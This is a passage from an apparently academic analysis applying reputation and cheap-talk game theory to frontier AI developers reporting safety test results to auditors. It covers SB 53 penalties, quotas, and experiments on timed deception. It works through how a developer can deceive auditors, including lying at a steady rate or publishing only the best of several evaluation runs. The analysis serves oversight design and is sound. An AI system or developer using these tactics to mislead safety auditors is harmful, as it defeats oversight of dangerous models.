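As δ approaches 1, the regions of costly incentives and exploitation shrink until the efficient region covers nearly every reputation. In the efficient region, the share of dangerous models that the strategic developer lies about approaches two thirds, the same as under its best binding rule. This is true whatever the commitment type's rate, even if it is only one in five.

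The ceiling formula gives a rate of two thirds for a developer with almost no reputation. Mathevet and colleagues assume that the rate rises with reputation when the developer is patient, as it did in all but one of the combinations they computed. For a very patient developer, one approval is a tiny part of the total payoff, so the gap in future payoff between an admission and a false clear is also tiny. Moving from a low reputation to a high one takes only a limited number of admissions, so the developer's payoff must be almost the same at both. A developer that could lie much more at high reputations would earn noticeably more there, so the rate must stay close to two thirds, except at reputations very near 0 or 1.

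The developer is indifferent between lying and admitting, so every mixture of the two earns it the same payoff. We can calculate that payoff from the mixture that would hold its reputation steady. Each false clear multiplies the odds that the developer is the commitment type by 0.2/(2/3), or 0.3, and each admission multiplies them by 0.8/(1/3), or 2.4, so eight false clears and eleven admissions almost exactly cancel out. The developer could therefore lie about 8 in 19 dangerous models, or 42%, indefinitely without losing its reputation. Together with the clear models, these lies would win approval for about 65% of all models.

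A developer known to always lie at the commitment type's rate would win approval 52% of the time, while the best binding rule achieves 80%. The best equilibrium payoff falls between the two because the developer in practice lies about two thirds of dangerous models, not 42%, and so gradually uses up its reputation. It wins approval 80% of the time while it is doing this, but once its reputation is close enough to zero, it can expect no more than the honest payoff of 40%.

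The reports never help an auditor facing a strategic and very patient developer. If the auditor starts with a 30% belief that the developer is the commitment type, it takes about twelve audited reports on average for that reputation to fall to 1%. The auditor keeps approving even then, because at a lying rate of two thirds a clear report is still very slightly more likely to be true than false. It is right 60% of the time, exactly as if it had ignored every report. Approving was reasonable at the start, when the developer might have been a more honest type.

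This convergence describes only the equilibrium that the developer likes best, and it requires the developer to be extremely patient. When the developer is less patient, it matters a good deal which type it can imitate. Mathevet and colleagues consider a version in which the developer first announces which of several types it is. They show that it can do better by claiming a lying rate further from that of the best binding rule. In one of their examples, with δ at 0.9 or 0.95, a strategic developer did better after claiming a lying rate of 20% on dangerous models than after claiming 30%, at every reputation up to 0.85.

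The reason is that an admission is weaker evidence for a type that lies a lot. If a strategic developer lies about two thirds of dangerous models, an admission multiplies the auditor's odds that the developer is a type that lies about 20% of them by 2.4, but it multiplies the odds for a type that lies about 60% by only 1.2. Mathevet and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed δ, if the type is close enough to the best binding rule, even the developer's best equilibrium earns it little more than honesty would, unless the auditor is nearly certain that the developer is that type. The very weak guarantee that Gossner's formula gives for such types is therefore not due only to the formula being too cautious.

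### Cover from honest mistakes

Lying at a steady rate only makes sense if a false clear doesn't end the developer's reputation at once. In the earliest work on the subject, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a lie did end it at once. In that model, a receiver decides whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that trust. As Mathevet and colleagues describe the model, the good type always tells the truth, while the bad type's interests are severely opposed to the receiver's. The bad type behaves like a friend until deceit would gain it the most.

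In the reporting game, this corresponds to a commitment type that always reports honestly and tests that never err. A false clear then lowers the developer's reputation from 30% to zero. The auditor now knows that the developer is strategic, so it has no reason to keep adjusting its belief.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to informants whose own information is unreliable. In its example, a financial journalist receives imperfect information about an asset and can also trade in it. The journalist is either compulsively honest or willing to mislead readers for profit. Because a wrong tip may be an honest mistake, it damages the journalist's reputation without destroying it, so a dishonest journalist can manipulate the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

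The 20% rate in the worked example is more naturally read as the share of dangerous models that an honest developer's tests miss, since it is hard to say why a developer would be committed to lying about exactly one in five. If a strategic developer used the same tests and also concealed three eighths of the dangers they found, it would file false clears for half of its dangerous models in all. The auditor's belief after a clear report would again be 0.62, and the developer's reputation would again move to 0.41 after an admission or 0.15 after a false clear. Partial belief can therefore come from known imperfections in testing, without a type that is committed to lying.

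Better tests therefore make a false clear more damaging to a developer's reputation, because an honest developer would issue fewer of them by mistake. If an honest developer's tests caught every dangerous model, a false clear could only be a lie.

A dishonest journalist wants readers to believe the opposite of the truth, whether the news is good or bad, because either mistake creates a profitable trade. The developer wants approval in both cases, so it has no reason to mislead the auditor about a clear model. Mathevet and colleagues point out that this difference makes their game harder to analyse. Bénabou and Laroque could look for an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the journalist's current reputation, and they found exactly one with payoffs that rise smoothly with reputation. The developer's game typically has no equilibrium of this kind, so the auditor may treat two developers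 with the same reputation differently, depending on how they acquired it.

### Why a reputation runs out

Readers of Bénabou and Laroque's dishonest journalist become more and more sure of his type, but never completely certain. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that this happens much more generally. Suppose observers see only noisy evidence of what a player does, which can never rule out the commitment type but would eventually reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour. Suppose too that in a single round the player would rather depart from the commitment type's rule. Then if the player is strategic, its reputation converges to zero in every equilibrium.

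In the reporting game, the result holds even if the checks are perfect, as long as the commitment type sometimes files false clears at random. An auditor who catches a false clear then can't be sure that the developer is strategic, just as it couldn't be if the checks were noisy.

Mailath and Samuelson give a proof by contradiction that again uses Gossner's relative entropy. Suppose the developer is strategic but its reputation has a chance of staying above some positive level forever. If its starting reputation is 30%, the auditor initially gives a 70% chance that the developer is strategic, so the auditor's total prediction error over all rounds can average no more than −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The auditor's forecast in each round is a weighted average of what it expects from the two types. If it kept expecting the types to behave differently, and kept giving substantial weight to the commitment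 type, its errors would add up to more than this limit. So it must eventually expect a strategic developer to lie at the same rate as the commitment type.

An auditor with that expectation approves on every clear report. The developer can't observe the expectation directly, but over time it can work out that the auditor will keep approving for many rounds, whatever the next few checks show. Lying then has no consequences for a long time, and the developer isn't patient enough for later ones to matter, so it lies about every dangerous model. The auditor can follow the same reasoning and must expect these lies. But that contradicts the conclusion that the auditor expects both types to lie at the same rate, so the reputation can't have lasted.

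This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for a patient player, which concerns the total payoff measured from the first round, with early rounds counting most. At δ = 0.99, everything after the 500th round makes up only 0.7% of the total, so a collapse in reputation at that point would barely affect the developer's payoff. The vanishing result holds the developer's patience fixed and describes what eventually happens, however many rounds that takes. By then, the reputation may be so low that the guarantee, recalculated from that round, is very weak. A lucky run of checks can raise the reputation temporarily, but such recoveries become less likely over time.

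In the noisy version of Mailath and Samuelson's product-choice game, the payoff guarantee holds for a patient enough firm, but there is also an equilibrium in which the firm almost certainly stops making an effort eventually and customers buy the standard product from then on.

A loss of trust in the distant future may matter little to the developer, but it seriously affects whoever is auditing when it happens. Mailath and Samuelson give two reasons to care about the long run, and both apply here. First, an outside observer often doesn't know how long a relationship has lasted, and may have come across it late. Second, someone concerned with everybody's welfare has to count the later customers as well as the early ones.

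The result that reputation vanishes requires either noisy checks or a commitment type that sometimes lies. If the checks are perfect and the commitment type is always honest, there can be an equilibrium in which a strategic developer also reports honestly in every round, so the auditor never learns which type it faces.

### A record without hidden types

In all these models, the developer stays partly honest because the auditor is unsure of the developer's type. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask what a track record can do when there are no hidden types and a sender is credible only because it wants people to listen to it later. In their example, a third of an online seller's goods are high quality, and each customer buys only if high quality is at least as likely as low. If the seller could bind itself to a rule for describing its goods, it would describe all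 the high-quality items and half of the low-quality ones as good, and sell two thirds of its stock.

Now suppose that every customer sees the full record of past claims and reviews, and that the reviews are always accurate. The seller will lie about every bad item unless each lie loses it as much in future sales as it gains now. It loses those sales during a spell in which customers ignore its claims. If the seller claims that half of its bad items are good, it makes a false claim in one round out of three. It sells two thirds of its stock but loses the equivalent of one third to punishment, which leaves it with one third, the same as if it had been honest. The punishment leaves customers no better or worse off, because at this lying rate they only break even on average when they buy.

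The same arithmetic applies to the developer. Lying about two thirds of dangerous models raises the share of models approved from 40% to 80%, but the necessary punishments bring that share back down to 40%. A more patient developer does no better. Best and Quigley show that a patient sender with a full public record can match its best binding rule only if feedback is perfect and the rule doesn't randomise.

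Noisy feedback lowers payoffs even for honest sellers and developers. If a review is right with probability p, a lie leads to a bad review only with probability p, so the punishment after a bad review has to be worth 1/p sales. Honest sellers suffer the same punishment whenever a customer wrongly leaves a bad review. With reviews that are 90% accurate, an honest seller's payoff falls from 33% to about 30%. With equally accurate checks, an honest developer's payoff would fall from 40% to about 36%.

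Repetition alone does not give a patient developer its full 80%, because the auditor sees individual lies but not the rate behind them. In an appendix, Mathevet and colleagues show that it would, even with no hidden types, if the auditor could observe the lying rate directly. The developer would then be punished only for departing from the agreed rate, so it would keep to that rate and never be punished.

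Hidden types avoid most of the waste. If there were none, the best possible future would be the same after every round, and punishing a lie would mean settling for a future that is worse for the developer and no better for the auditor. Hidden types give the developer a reputation that it can run down or build up, like a stock of goods. A false clear uses some of it and an admission adds to it, so the developer moves value between the present and the future instead of destroying it. But a strategic developer lies often enough to keep running its reputation down, so even one that averages 65% over the whole game ends up with none.

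Best and Quigley's own solution is an intermediary, which they call a review aggregator, that keeps the full record and shows customers only a rating of good or bad. A good rating lasts for many rounds, after which the aggregator tests whether the seller's claims have matched the facts often enough. A seller that passes gets another long spell with a good rating. One that fails is rated bad for a fixed number of rounds, during which customers ignore its claims. Customers don't know when the next test is due.

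Suppose an aggregator did this for the developer over a run of 100 models, 40 of them clear and 60 dangerous, and allowed it 38 false clears. An auditor with the full record could see when the developer had used up its allowance and had to be honest. It could also see when the run was nearly over and plenty of the allowance was left, and would then expect a lie and reject the report. An auditor that sees only a good rating can't tell these situations apart, so it has to judge each clear report by the average. Of the 78 clear reports, 40 are true, or 51%, so it approves them all. The developer wins approval for 78 models and passes its test, with no punishment along the way.

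This requires keeping the auditor unsure of the date. If the aggregator only delayed publishing the record, an auditor that knew when the next test was due could still work out when the developer was most likely to lie.

As real-world support, Best and Quigley cite a 2002 rule from the American securities dealers' association that made brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and prices responded more strongly to those that remained. This fits the idea that a summary can restrain a sender and make it more believable. But the rule didn't require brokerages to disclose how often their recommendations were right, so it supervised them much more loosely than the aggregator in the model does.

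The published version, *Persuasion for the long run* (2024), states more generally that, with a suitable coarse record, a sender can sustain any pattern of communication it prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without punishments that lower payoffs. For the developer, that includes its best binding rule, under which the auditor gains nothing from the reports. It also includes honest reporting, even when the checks are noisy. The rating's designer chooses between these two outcomes by setting how many false clears a developer can file and still pass.

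## What an audit must reveal for a reputation to form

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the auditor checks every report, including those it rejected, and learns the truth about the model. The theorems require only that honest and dishonest reporting produce different patterns of evidence over time, so noisy checks can be enough. But if a dishonest reporting rule produces exactly the same record as honesty, a developer can imitate the honest type forever without convincing anyone, because its record fits the dishonest rule equally well.

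### Distrust that prevents learning

The simplest example of a reputation failing to form comes from Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 paper. Mailath and Samuelson call it the *purchase game*. In each round, a new customer decides whether to buy from a long-lived firm. If she buys, the firm then chooses high or low effort. High effort gives each side a payoff of 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. If she doesn't buy, both get 0. She therefore buys only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low.

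The firm would like to commit to high effort and earn 1 per round. But suppose the first customer thinks low effort is more likely and walks away. The firm then makes no choice of effort, and the second customer learns only that the first one didn't buy. She is in the same position, so she walks away too. Even if customers think the firm might be the type that always chooses high effort, there is an equilibrium in which the firm earns nothing forever, however patient it is. The product-choice game avoided this because customers saw the firm's effort, or some sign of it, whichever product they bought.

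An auditor that blocks a model may likewise never find out whether the model was dangerous, because nobody gets to use it. The earlier figure of seven to nine distrustful rounds assumed that the auditor checks the models it rejects. Checking only some of them would still let the auditor learn, but more slowly. If it checked a random one in ten rejected reports, the bound of nine rounds would rise to about 90.

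Unlike the firm, the developer files a report even when the auditor is certain to reject the model, so the auditor always has past reports to learn from. How much the auditor can learn depends on what else could have produced those reports.

### Reports without the truth behind them

Suppose the auditor sees every past report but checks only the models it approves. As before, 40% of models are clear, and the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is honest. It expects a strategic developer to ignore its test results and file clear reports for a random 40% of models. After a clear report, the auditor therefore believes the probability that the model is clear is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%, so it rejects the model.

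The honest type also files clear reports for 40% of models. Any sequence of reports is therefore as likely to come from one type as from the other, so after a thousand honest reports the developer's reputation is still 10%. A strategic developer has no reason to change its behaviour, since the auditor will reject its models whatever it reports. The same equilibrium exists at any reputation below one sixth.

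*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies the general version of this problem. In each round, a long-lived player privately observes something and then acts. Later opponents see the actions but not the observations, so they can learn how often the player takes each action but not which observations lead to it. Fudenberg and Levine's lower bound on the player's payoff must therefore allow for the worst response, from the player's point of view, that is a best response to some rule with the same action frequencies. In the reporting game, rejecting every model is a best response to random reports with the same frequencies, so the bound is zero.

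In their main example, which is about deterrence, a new opponent decides each round whether to attack a defender. The defender gets a signal, say 90% accurate, of whether an attack has happened, and then fights or accommodates. The opponent would not attack if it expected the defender to fight exactly when the signal indicated an attack. The following payoffs for the defender fit their assumptions.

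| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Defender accommodates | 1 | 0.3 |
| Defender fights | 0.5 | 0 |

In a single round the defender always does better by accommodating, so opponents attack and it earns 0.37 on average. If it could commit to fighting whenever it detected an attack, nobody would attack and it would earn 0.9, missing out only in the 10% of rounds with a false alarm. But future opponents see only whether it fought, so they can't distinguish it from a defender that fights just as often at random, which would deter nobody. The classic bound therefore guarantees the defender only 0.1, less than it would earn by never fighting.

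Luo and Wolitzky get a much better guarantee by asking which of these rules a strategic defender would choose. Fighting lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 when it has detected no attack and by 0.3 when it has detected one. Moving a fight from a round with no detected attack to a round with one therefore raises its payoff by 0.2, and future opponents can't tell the difference. So if the defender is going to fight a certain share of the time, it should fight after detected attacks. Luo and Wolitzky call a rule *confound-defeating* if it is strictly better for the player than every other rule that would leave the same record.

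The proof starts like Gossner's. If the defender always follows the deterrent rule, opponents eventually predict correctly how often it will fight. They also know that a strategic defender fighting that often would be following the deterrent rule, because any other way of fighting that often would give it a lower payoff. So it no longer matters to them whether they face the commitment type or a strategic defender, and they stop attacking. A patient enough defender is guaranteed a payoff close to 0.9 in every equilibrium, however unlikely the commitment type is.

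Suppose that the defender's payoff from fighting when no attack has been detected is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Such a fight lowers its payoff by only 0.2, so a strategic defender would rather fight opponents that have left it alone. Opponents expect this and have no reason not to attack. If the commitment type is unlikely enough, the defender's payoff is little more than 0.37 in any equilibrium, even if it is extremely patient. The deterrent rule and its value are unchanged, but the guarantee is gone because the defender no longer has a private reason to follow the rule.

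### A small cost of lying

A developer that cares only about approvals has no such reason either. It is indifferent between all the reporting rules that leave the same record, because they all win the same approvals. A small cost of lying breaks the tie. Write c(report, truth) for what a report costs the developer, given the truth about the model. The condition is

c(clear, dangerous) + c(dangerous, clear) > c(clear, clear) + c(dangerous, dangerous).

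If reporting danger costs nothing, a false all-clear need only cost more than a true one. Economists call such a cost function strictly submodular.

The developer in our earlier example files clear reports at random for 40 models in 100. On average, 24 of those reports are false, and it reports 24 safe models as dangerous. If it swapped its reports on these two groups, it would be reporting honestly and would still file 40 clear reports. The developer gains from this swap if false clear reports lower its payoff even slightly. The auditor therefore can't expect a strategic developer to report at random, and the equilibrium with permanent distrust disappears.

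The result covers *monotone* reporting rules. In the reporting game, a rule is monotone if it does not combine clearing some dangerous models with reporting some safe ones as dangerous. If the auditor gives a monotone type some probability, a very patient developer is guaranteed nearly what it would earn by committing to that type's rule, less the small cost of lying. Honest reporting is monotone, but so is the developer's best binding rule, which clears every safe model and two thirds of the dangerous ones. A cost of lying can therefore help a developer build a reputation for a rule that involves a lot of lying, because it makes the developer's conduct predictable from its record but not necessarily honest.

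The learning need not be slow. When lying carries a penalty, an auditor that distrusts clear reports must expect one for every safe model and at least as many false ones. It therefore expects clear reports for at least 80% of models, while an honest developer files them for 40%. By Gossner's method, the auditor's prediction error is then at least 0.38 per report. With a 1% prior on the honest type, it can distrust the developer for at most about 12 reports on average, only slightly more than the seven to nine when it checks everything.

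This calculation assumes the auditor knows that 40% of models are clear. If only 20% were, the same record of 40 clear reports in 100 could contain 20 false ones. An auditor of frontier models has no reliable estimate of this percentage, and any estimate would go out of date as models became more capable.

It also assumes that the honest type is the only commitment type. The auditor might suspect that some developers file clear reports out of habit, at about the right rate, without looking at the results. A disincentive to lie doesn't affect such a type, and its record looks just like the honest type's. Luo and Wolitzky show that the guarantee survives if the honest type is likely enough relative to these habitual types. In the reporting game it doesn't have to be very likely, since an auditor sure it faced one of these two types would approve clear reports as long as the honest type was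 more than a fifth as likely as the habitual one.

### Whether a legal penalty is such a cost

Luo and Wolitzky consider a sender that publicly agrees to bear a small penalty for lying. A law against false safety statements might impose such a penalty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new frontier model. These summaries can appear in a system card. The law forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue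 to recover it.

As written, a fine of this kind has the right form, because it applies to a false clear and not to a true one. The good-faith exemption doesn't undermine this, because the developer in the model sees only its test result and still follows the honest rule if it truthfully reports a result that turns out to be wrong.

However, the theorem assumes that the developer is penalized whenever it lies, even though the auditor never finds out. A guilty conscience might work like this, but a fine requires someone to establish that the statement was false, so the Attorney General must learn the truth at least some of the time, even if the auditor never does. One way is through employees, whom SB 53 protects when they report violations. Independent audits would have been another, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments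 to the bill removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million. If the fine only has to break a tie, losing the audits matters more than the smaller fine, since even a small fine would be enough if the developer had a real chance of paying it.

The developer may not be indifferent about which models get approved, though. The reporting game treats all approvals as equally valuable, but a model crosses a danger threshold by being more capable, and more capable models may well earn more. Suppose approval is worth 1.1 for a dangerous model and 1 for a safe one, and a false clear carries an expected fine worth 0.05. When the auditor is approving clear reports, the developer gains 0.05 each time it gives a clear report to a dangerous model instead of a safe one, without changing its record. It is now like the defender that prefers to fight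 when nobody has attacked. An auditor that thought the developer was probably strategic couldn't trust its clear reports, however long the developer's record.

The expected fine therefore has to exceed the extra value of getting a dangerous model approved. This condition is much harder for SB 53 to meet. Its fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and even the smallest of these takes in more than the maximum fine in a day. Fines this small would work only if getting a dangerous model approved were worth almost nothing extra. A developer could also avoid the fine by choosing a test that most dangerous models pass and reporting the passes truthfully, unless the Attorney General could show that doing so was misleading or unreasonable.

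It is too early to judge enforcement of California's frontier AI law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without following its own safety framework. Outsiders can make such accusations but can't sue for the penalty. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was still discussing the choices California faced in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

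### Quotas instead of checks

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a model with no checks or hidden types, in which lying does not directly reduce the sender's payoff. The receiver never learns whether a message was true, and the sender never learns how the receiver responded. The receiver can only count messages and hold the sender to a quota.

In the reporting game, the auditor might divide models into blocks of 100 and set a quota of 80 clear reports and 20 reports of danger. Once the developer has used up its quota of one kind, the auditor treats further reports of that kind as the other kind. The developer gets 80 approvals per block whatever it does, so it loses nothing by following its best binding rule. Jain proves that a sender that wants approval regardless of the truth can reach its full commitment payoff this way.

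A quota of 40 clear reports would support honesty in the same way, since the developer would get 40 approvals whichever models it cleared. But it would also have no reason to prefer clearing the safe ones, and if dangerous models were worth slightly more, it would use its quota on them. For senders whose payoff depends on the truth, Jain guarantees only the payoffs from rules that the sender wouldn't swap for another with the same message counts, so such a sender may recover only part of its commitment payoff.

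The result also depends on what counts as an equilibrium. Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, in which no sufficiently patient player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Near the end of a block, the auditor may have to turn down a clear report that it has good reason to believe. Uniform equilibrium allows this because it happens in only a small share of rounds. In a 2022 paper on a similar game, Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos required the receiver to make its best choice after every message. They found that repetition then does not help a sender that wants approval regardless of the truth.

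Quotas thus shift the commitment problem from the developer to the auditor, which has to keep to a quota even when that looks like a mistake. This may be easier for a regulator with published rules than for a customer choosing a model. But the auditor would again need to know roughly how many models should be clear, and even if it did, the equilibrium in which it ignores every report would still exist.

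### Publishing the best of several runs

A developer can also mislead an auditor without misreporting any result, by running a test several times and publishing only the best run. Suppose 40% of models are clear, and a test always passes a clear model but passes a dangerous one 20% of the time by luck, independently on each run. The table shows the probability that a model with a published pass is clear, if the auditor knows how many runs the developer made.

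| Runs per model | Dangerous models that pass at least once | Chance that a model with a published pass is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 77% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% |
| 3 | 49% | 58% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 5 | 67% | Just under 50% |

With five runs, slightly more than two thirds of dangerous models get a published pass, so the auditor should reject every published pass. But each pass really happened, so an auditor that inspects the logs of the published run and recalculates the score will confirm it. A developer that runs each test once and a developer that runs it five times will both have perfect records, so the auditor can never use these checks to tell them apart.

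About 52 of every 100 models pass when the developer runs the test once, and about 80 pass when it runs the test five times, but this difference helps the auditor only if it knows how many models are really clear. The auditor would learn far more by repeating the test, because a dangerous model that passed by luck would fail a fresh run 80% of the time. California's ban on misleading statements might cover the practice, but the Attorney General would first have to find out about the other runs.

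An auditor that doesn't know how many times the developer ran the test has to average over the possibilities. If it thinks one run and five runs are equally likely, it gives a model with a published pass a 60% chance of being safe. That figure would be 77% if the auditor knew there had been only one run, but the developer can't prove this by publishing the result alone. The auditor therefore remains unsure that the model is safe, even though it knows that the published result is accurate.

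The discount doesn't always hurt the sender, who can offset it by choosing a harder test. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer must be at least 75% confident that it is good to buy it. The buyer doesn't know how many tests the seller can run, but after each test there is an even chance that the seller can't run another. The seller repeats a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time, and shows the buyer a single pass if it gets one. If the buyer knew the test had been run only once, a pass would make them 83% confident. Allowing for hidden runs reduces this to exactly 75%, so the buyer still buys. The seller makes a sale two thirds of the time, as often as with a binding commitment.

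The general result behind this example uses a weak notion of equilibrium, which lets the buyer believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even one that contains conclusive proof. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) requires the receiver to accept such proof. In this model, the sender commits publicly to one test and to publishing its result. It can then privately run more tests, up to a limit that only it knows, and publish whichever of those results it likes, but it can't falsify anything.

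If the only decisions are approval and rejection, this freedom need not hurt the developer. Under the developer's best public test, a model that fails is certain to be dangerous, so further tests can't help. A model that passes is approved, which is what the developer wants. But real decisions often have a middle option, such as release with extra safeguards.

Suppose the auditor gives a model full release if it is at least two thirds likely to be clear, restricted release if it is at least one third likely, and otherwise blocks it. These decisions are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the developer. If 30 models in 100 are clear, the developer's best public test passes all 30 and 60 of the 70 dangerous ones. A third of the models that pass are clear, so all 90 get restricted release and the developer earns an average of 1.8 per model.

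Now suppose half of all developers can privately run a second, conclusive test. They would run it on every model that passed the first and publish the result only when the model was clear, to get full release. The auditor therefore becomes suspicious of a pass with no second result. Out of every 100 models, 75 fall into this group, of which 15 are clear models from developers that couldn't run the second test and 60 are dangerous. Each has only a 20% chance of being clear, so the auditor blocks them all, and the original plan no longer works. Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the developer its 1.8 in this case.

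The general argument compares developers with different limits on how many tests they can run. A developer that can run one more test than another can copy the other's plan, then make the extra test a conclusive one and publish the result only if it helps. If the plan often leaves models in the middle category, each increase in the limit raises the payoff by a definite amount. When the auditor thinks many different limits are reasonably likely, these gains would add up to more than the developer could earn, so no equilibrium can come close to the commitment payoff.

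The auditor may benefit from this. If a developer might have run any number of hidden tests, there is an equilibrium in which the auditor assumes the worst about anything the developer hasn't proved. The developer responds by committing to a public test that reveals everything. In the example, the developer's payoff falls to 0.9, but the auditor makes the right decision about every model. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the developer does better in some other equilibria.

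The developer loses because the auditor is unsure how many tests it ran. If the auditor knew that the developer could run at most four extra tests, the developer could publish four extra results, even worthless ones, and prove that it was hiding nothing. An audit that counts test runs can therefore show whether results were hidden, which an audit of published results can't. Registering tests in advance might achieve the same, but only if developers comply. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that were legally required to report their results to the US drug regulator within a year. It found that only about 41% had done so on time.

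## Experiments and market data on how people discount checked reports

The theory so far assumes that auditors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that developers can predict how auditors will respond. Laboratory experiments can test these assumptions directly, because the researchers set the odds and see every lie. Researchers have less control when they study real markets, but many of the people in those markets are professionals with a lot of money at stake.

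Senders in cheap-talk experiments usually reveal more than they would in equilibrium, even in a single round, though they also exaggerate. The exaggeration might only result from making senders choose from a few fixed messages. To test this, Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, had people write their own messages, as AI companies do in system cards, and again found both more honesty than in equilibrium and exaggeration. Experiments on reputation therefore have to separate its effect from the honesty people show without it.

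### A reputation for repaying loans

Laboratory work on reputation began with a lending game in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988). In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then either repays it or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more by keeping the money, but there is a small chance that the borrower is an honest type, whose payoffs make repaying the better choice.

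Suppose a lender makes a loan only if repayment is at least 80% likely. In the eighth and last play, an ordinary borrower keeps the money, so the lender must be at least 80% sure that the borrower is honest. In the seventh, an ordinary borrower repays just often enough for a repayment to raise its reputation (the lender's probability that it is honest) to 80%. If its reputation was r beforehand, the total chance of repayment is r/0.8 by Bayes' rule, so the lender makes the loan if r is at least 0.64. The required reputation is multiplied by another 0.8 for each earlier play, so about 17% is enough in the first. Ordinary borrowers should therefore repay at first and default increasingly often towards the end.

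Camerer and Weigelt found that people behaved roughly as this theory predicts. Borrowers built up trust and then exploited it, and lenders trusted the borrowers they faced about as much as was warranted. The remaining deviations made sense if players also believed there was about a 17% chance that a borrower would repay even when repaying was against its interest. Camerer and Weigelt called this belief a "homemade prior". In the illustration, it would be just enough to start lending even if no borrowers were paid to be honest. This is encouraging for Fudenberg and Levine's theorems, which assume the auditor has some such belief but don't explain where it would come from.

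Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted in a direction the theory didn't predict, and a homemade prior couldn't explain the shift. Their own data also implied a prior inconsistent with the original estimate. The theory described the rise and fall of a reputation fairly well, but it didn't reliably predict how people respond to new incentives, and anyone using it to set fines for AI developers would need that prediction to be right.

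The experimenters also created the honest type and set how common it was. An auditor of AI developers starts without a comparable figure for how common honest developers are.

### Telling the truth until it matters

A developer might report honestly on a series of minor models and then lie about its most important one. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a similar game in Paris with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. Each receiver faced one sender for 20 periods. In each period, the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a report. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1 before learning the truth. The payoffs made it best for receivers to choose the probability they gave to a 1, so the distance between the report and the choice measures how much they discounted the report.

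The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people, who earned more the further they led the receiver from the truth.

A single lie reveals that the sender is human. If all the human senders waited until the fifth period to lie, they would lose money by being truthful in the first four, and receivers would expect the lie in the fifth. In equilibrium, human senders therefore spread their first lies over the first five periods, and only 14% tell the truth four times and then lie. In the experiment, 28% did this, and they earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

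The tactic worked because receivers didn't become more careful when the stakes rose. In equilibrium, a receiver who has seen no lies discounts the fourth report by 8% and the fifth by 35%. Actual receivers discounted both by about 29%. So many senders waited until the fifth period to lie that about half of the fifth reports from senders with a clean record were false, and the right discount was therefore about 50%.

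In the other periods, receivers were too suspicious of senders with clean records. After the fifth period, nearly all of these senders were computers. Receivers still discounted their reports by about 11% in the ninth period, and the average discount never fell below 6%.

Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that most receivers reasoned too simply. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. If a receiver takes this to mean half the time in every period, then after four true reports it puts the chance that the sender is a computer at

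0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴) = 80%,

and it discounts the fifth report by only 10%. Among receivers who had seen four true reports, 57% had never increased their discount from one period to the next, including in the fifth, which fits this reasoning. Another 24% trusted more and more until the fourth period and became warier in the fifth. The wary group could expect to earn 695 points over those five periods, compared with 615 for the others.

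Everyone played the game five times with different partners, so receivers had a chance to learn. In the last two games, 30% of receivers who had previously met a sender using this tactic became wary in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. In separate sessions where receivers also knew how senders were paid, the tactic was profitable in the first two games but no better than other tactics after that.

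An expert auditor knows that a developer wants approval, so it's more like the receivers in those sessions, who knew the sender's motive. In the last two games, 60% of the receivers who had been deceived before were wary in the fifth period, compared with 17% of those who hadn't. The samples were small, but the results suggest that an auditor who understands a developer's incentives may still be unprepared for a well-timed lie if it has never experienced one.

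The experiment is less informative about whether reputation can keep a sender honest. In the 20-period game, each human sender had to tell between 9 and 11 lies, so nobody could stay honest throughout. Senders also gained from misleading receivers in either direction, like Bénabou and Laroque's journalist, whereas a developer only wants approval. The results also changed sharply when the game ended after the fifth period, with only 5% of senders using the tactic. Neither the standard theory nor Ettinger and Jehiel's alternative explains this.

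### What it took to get honest reports

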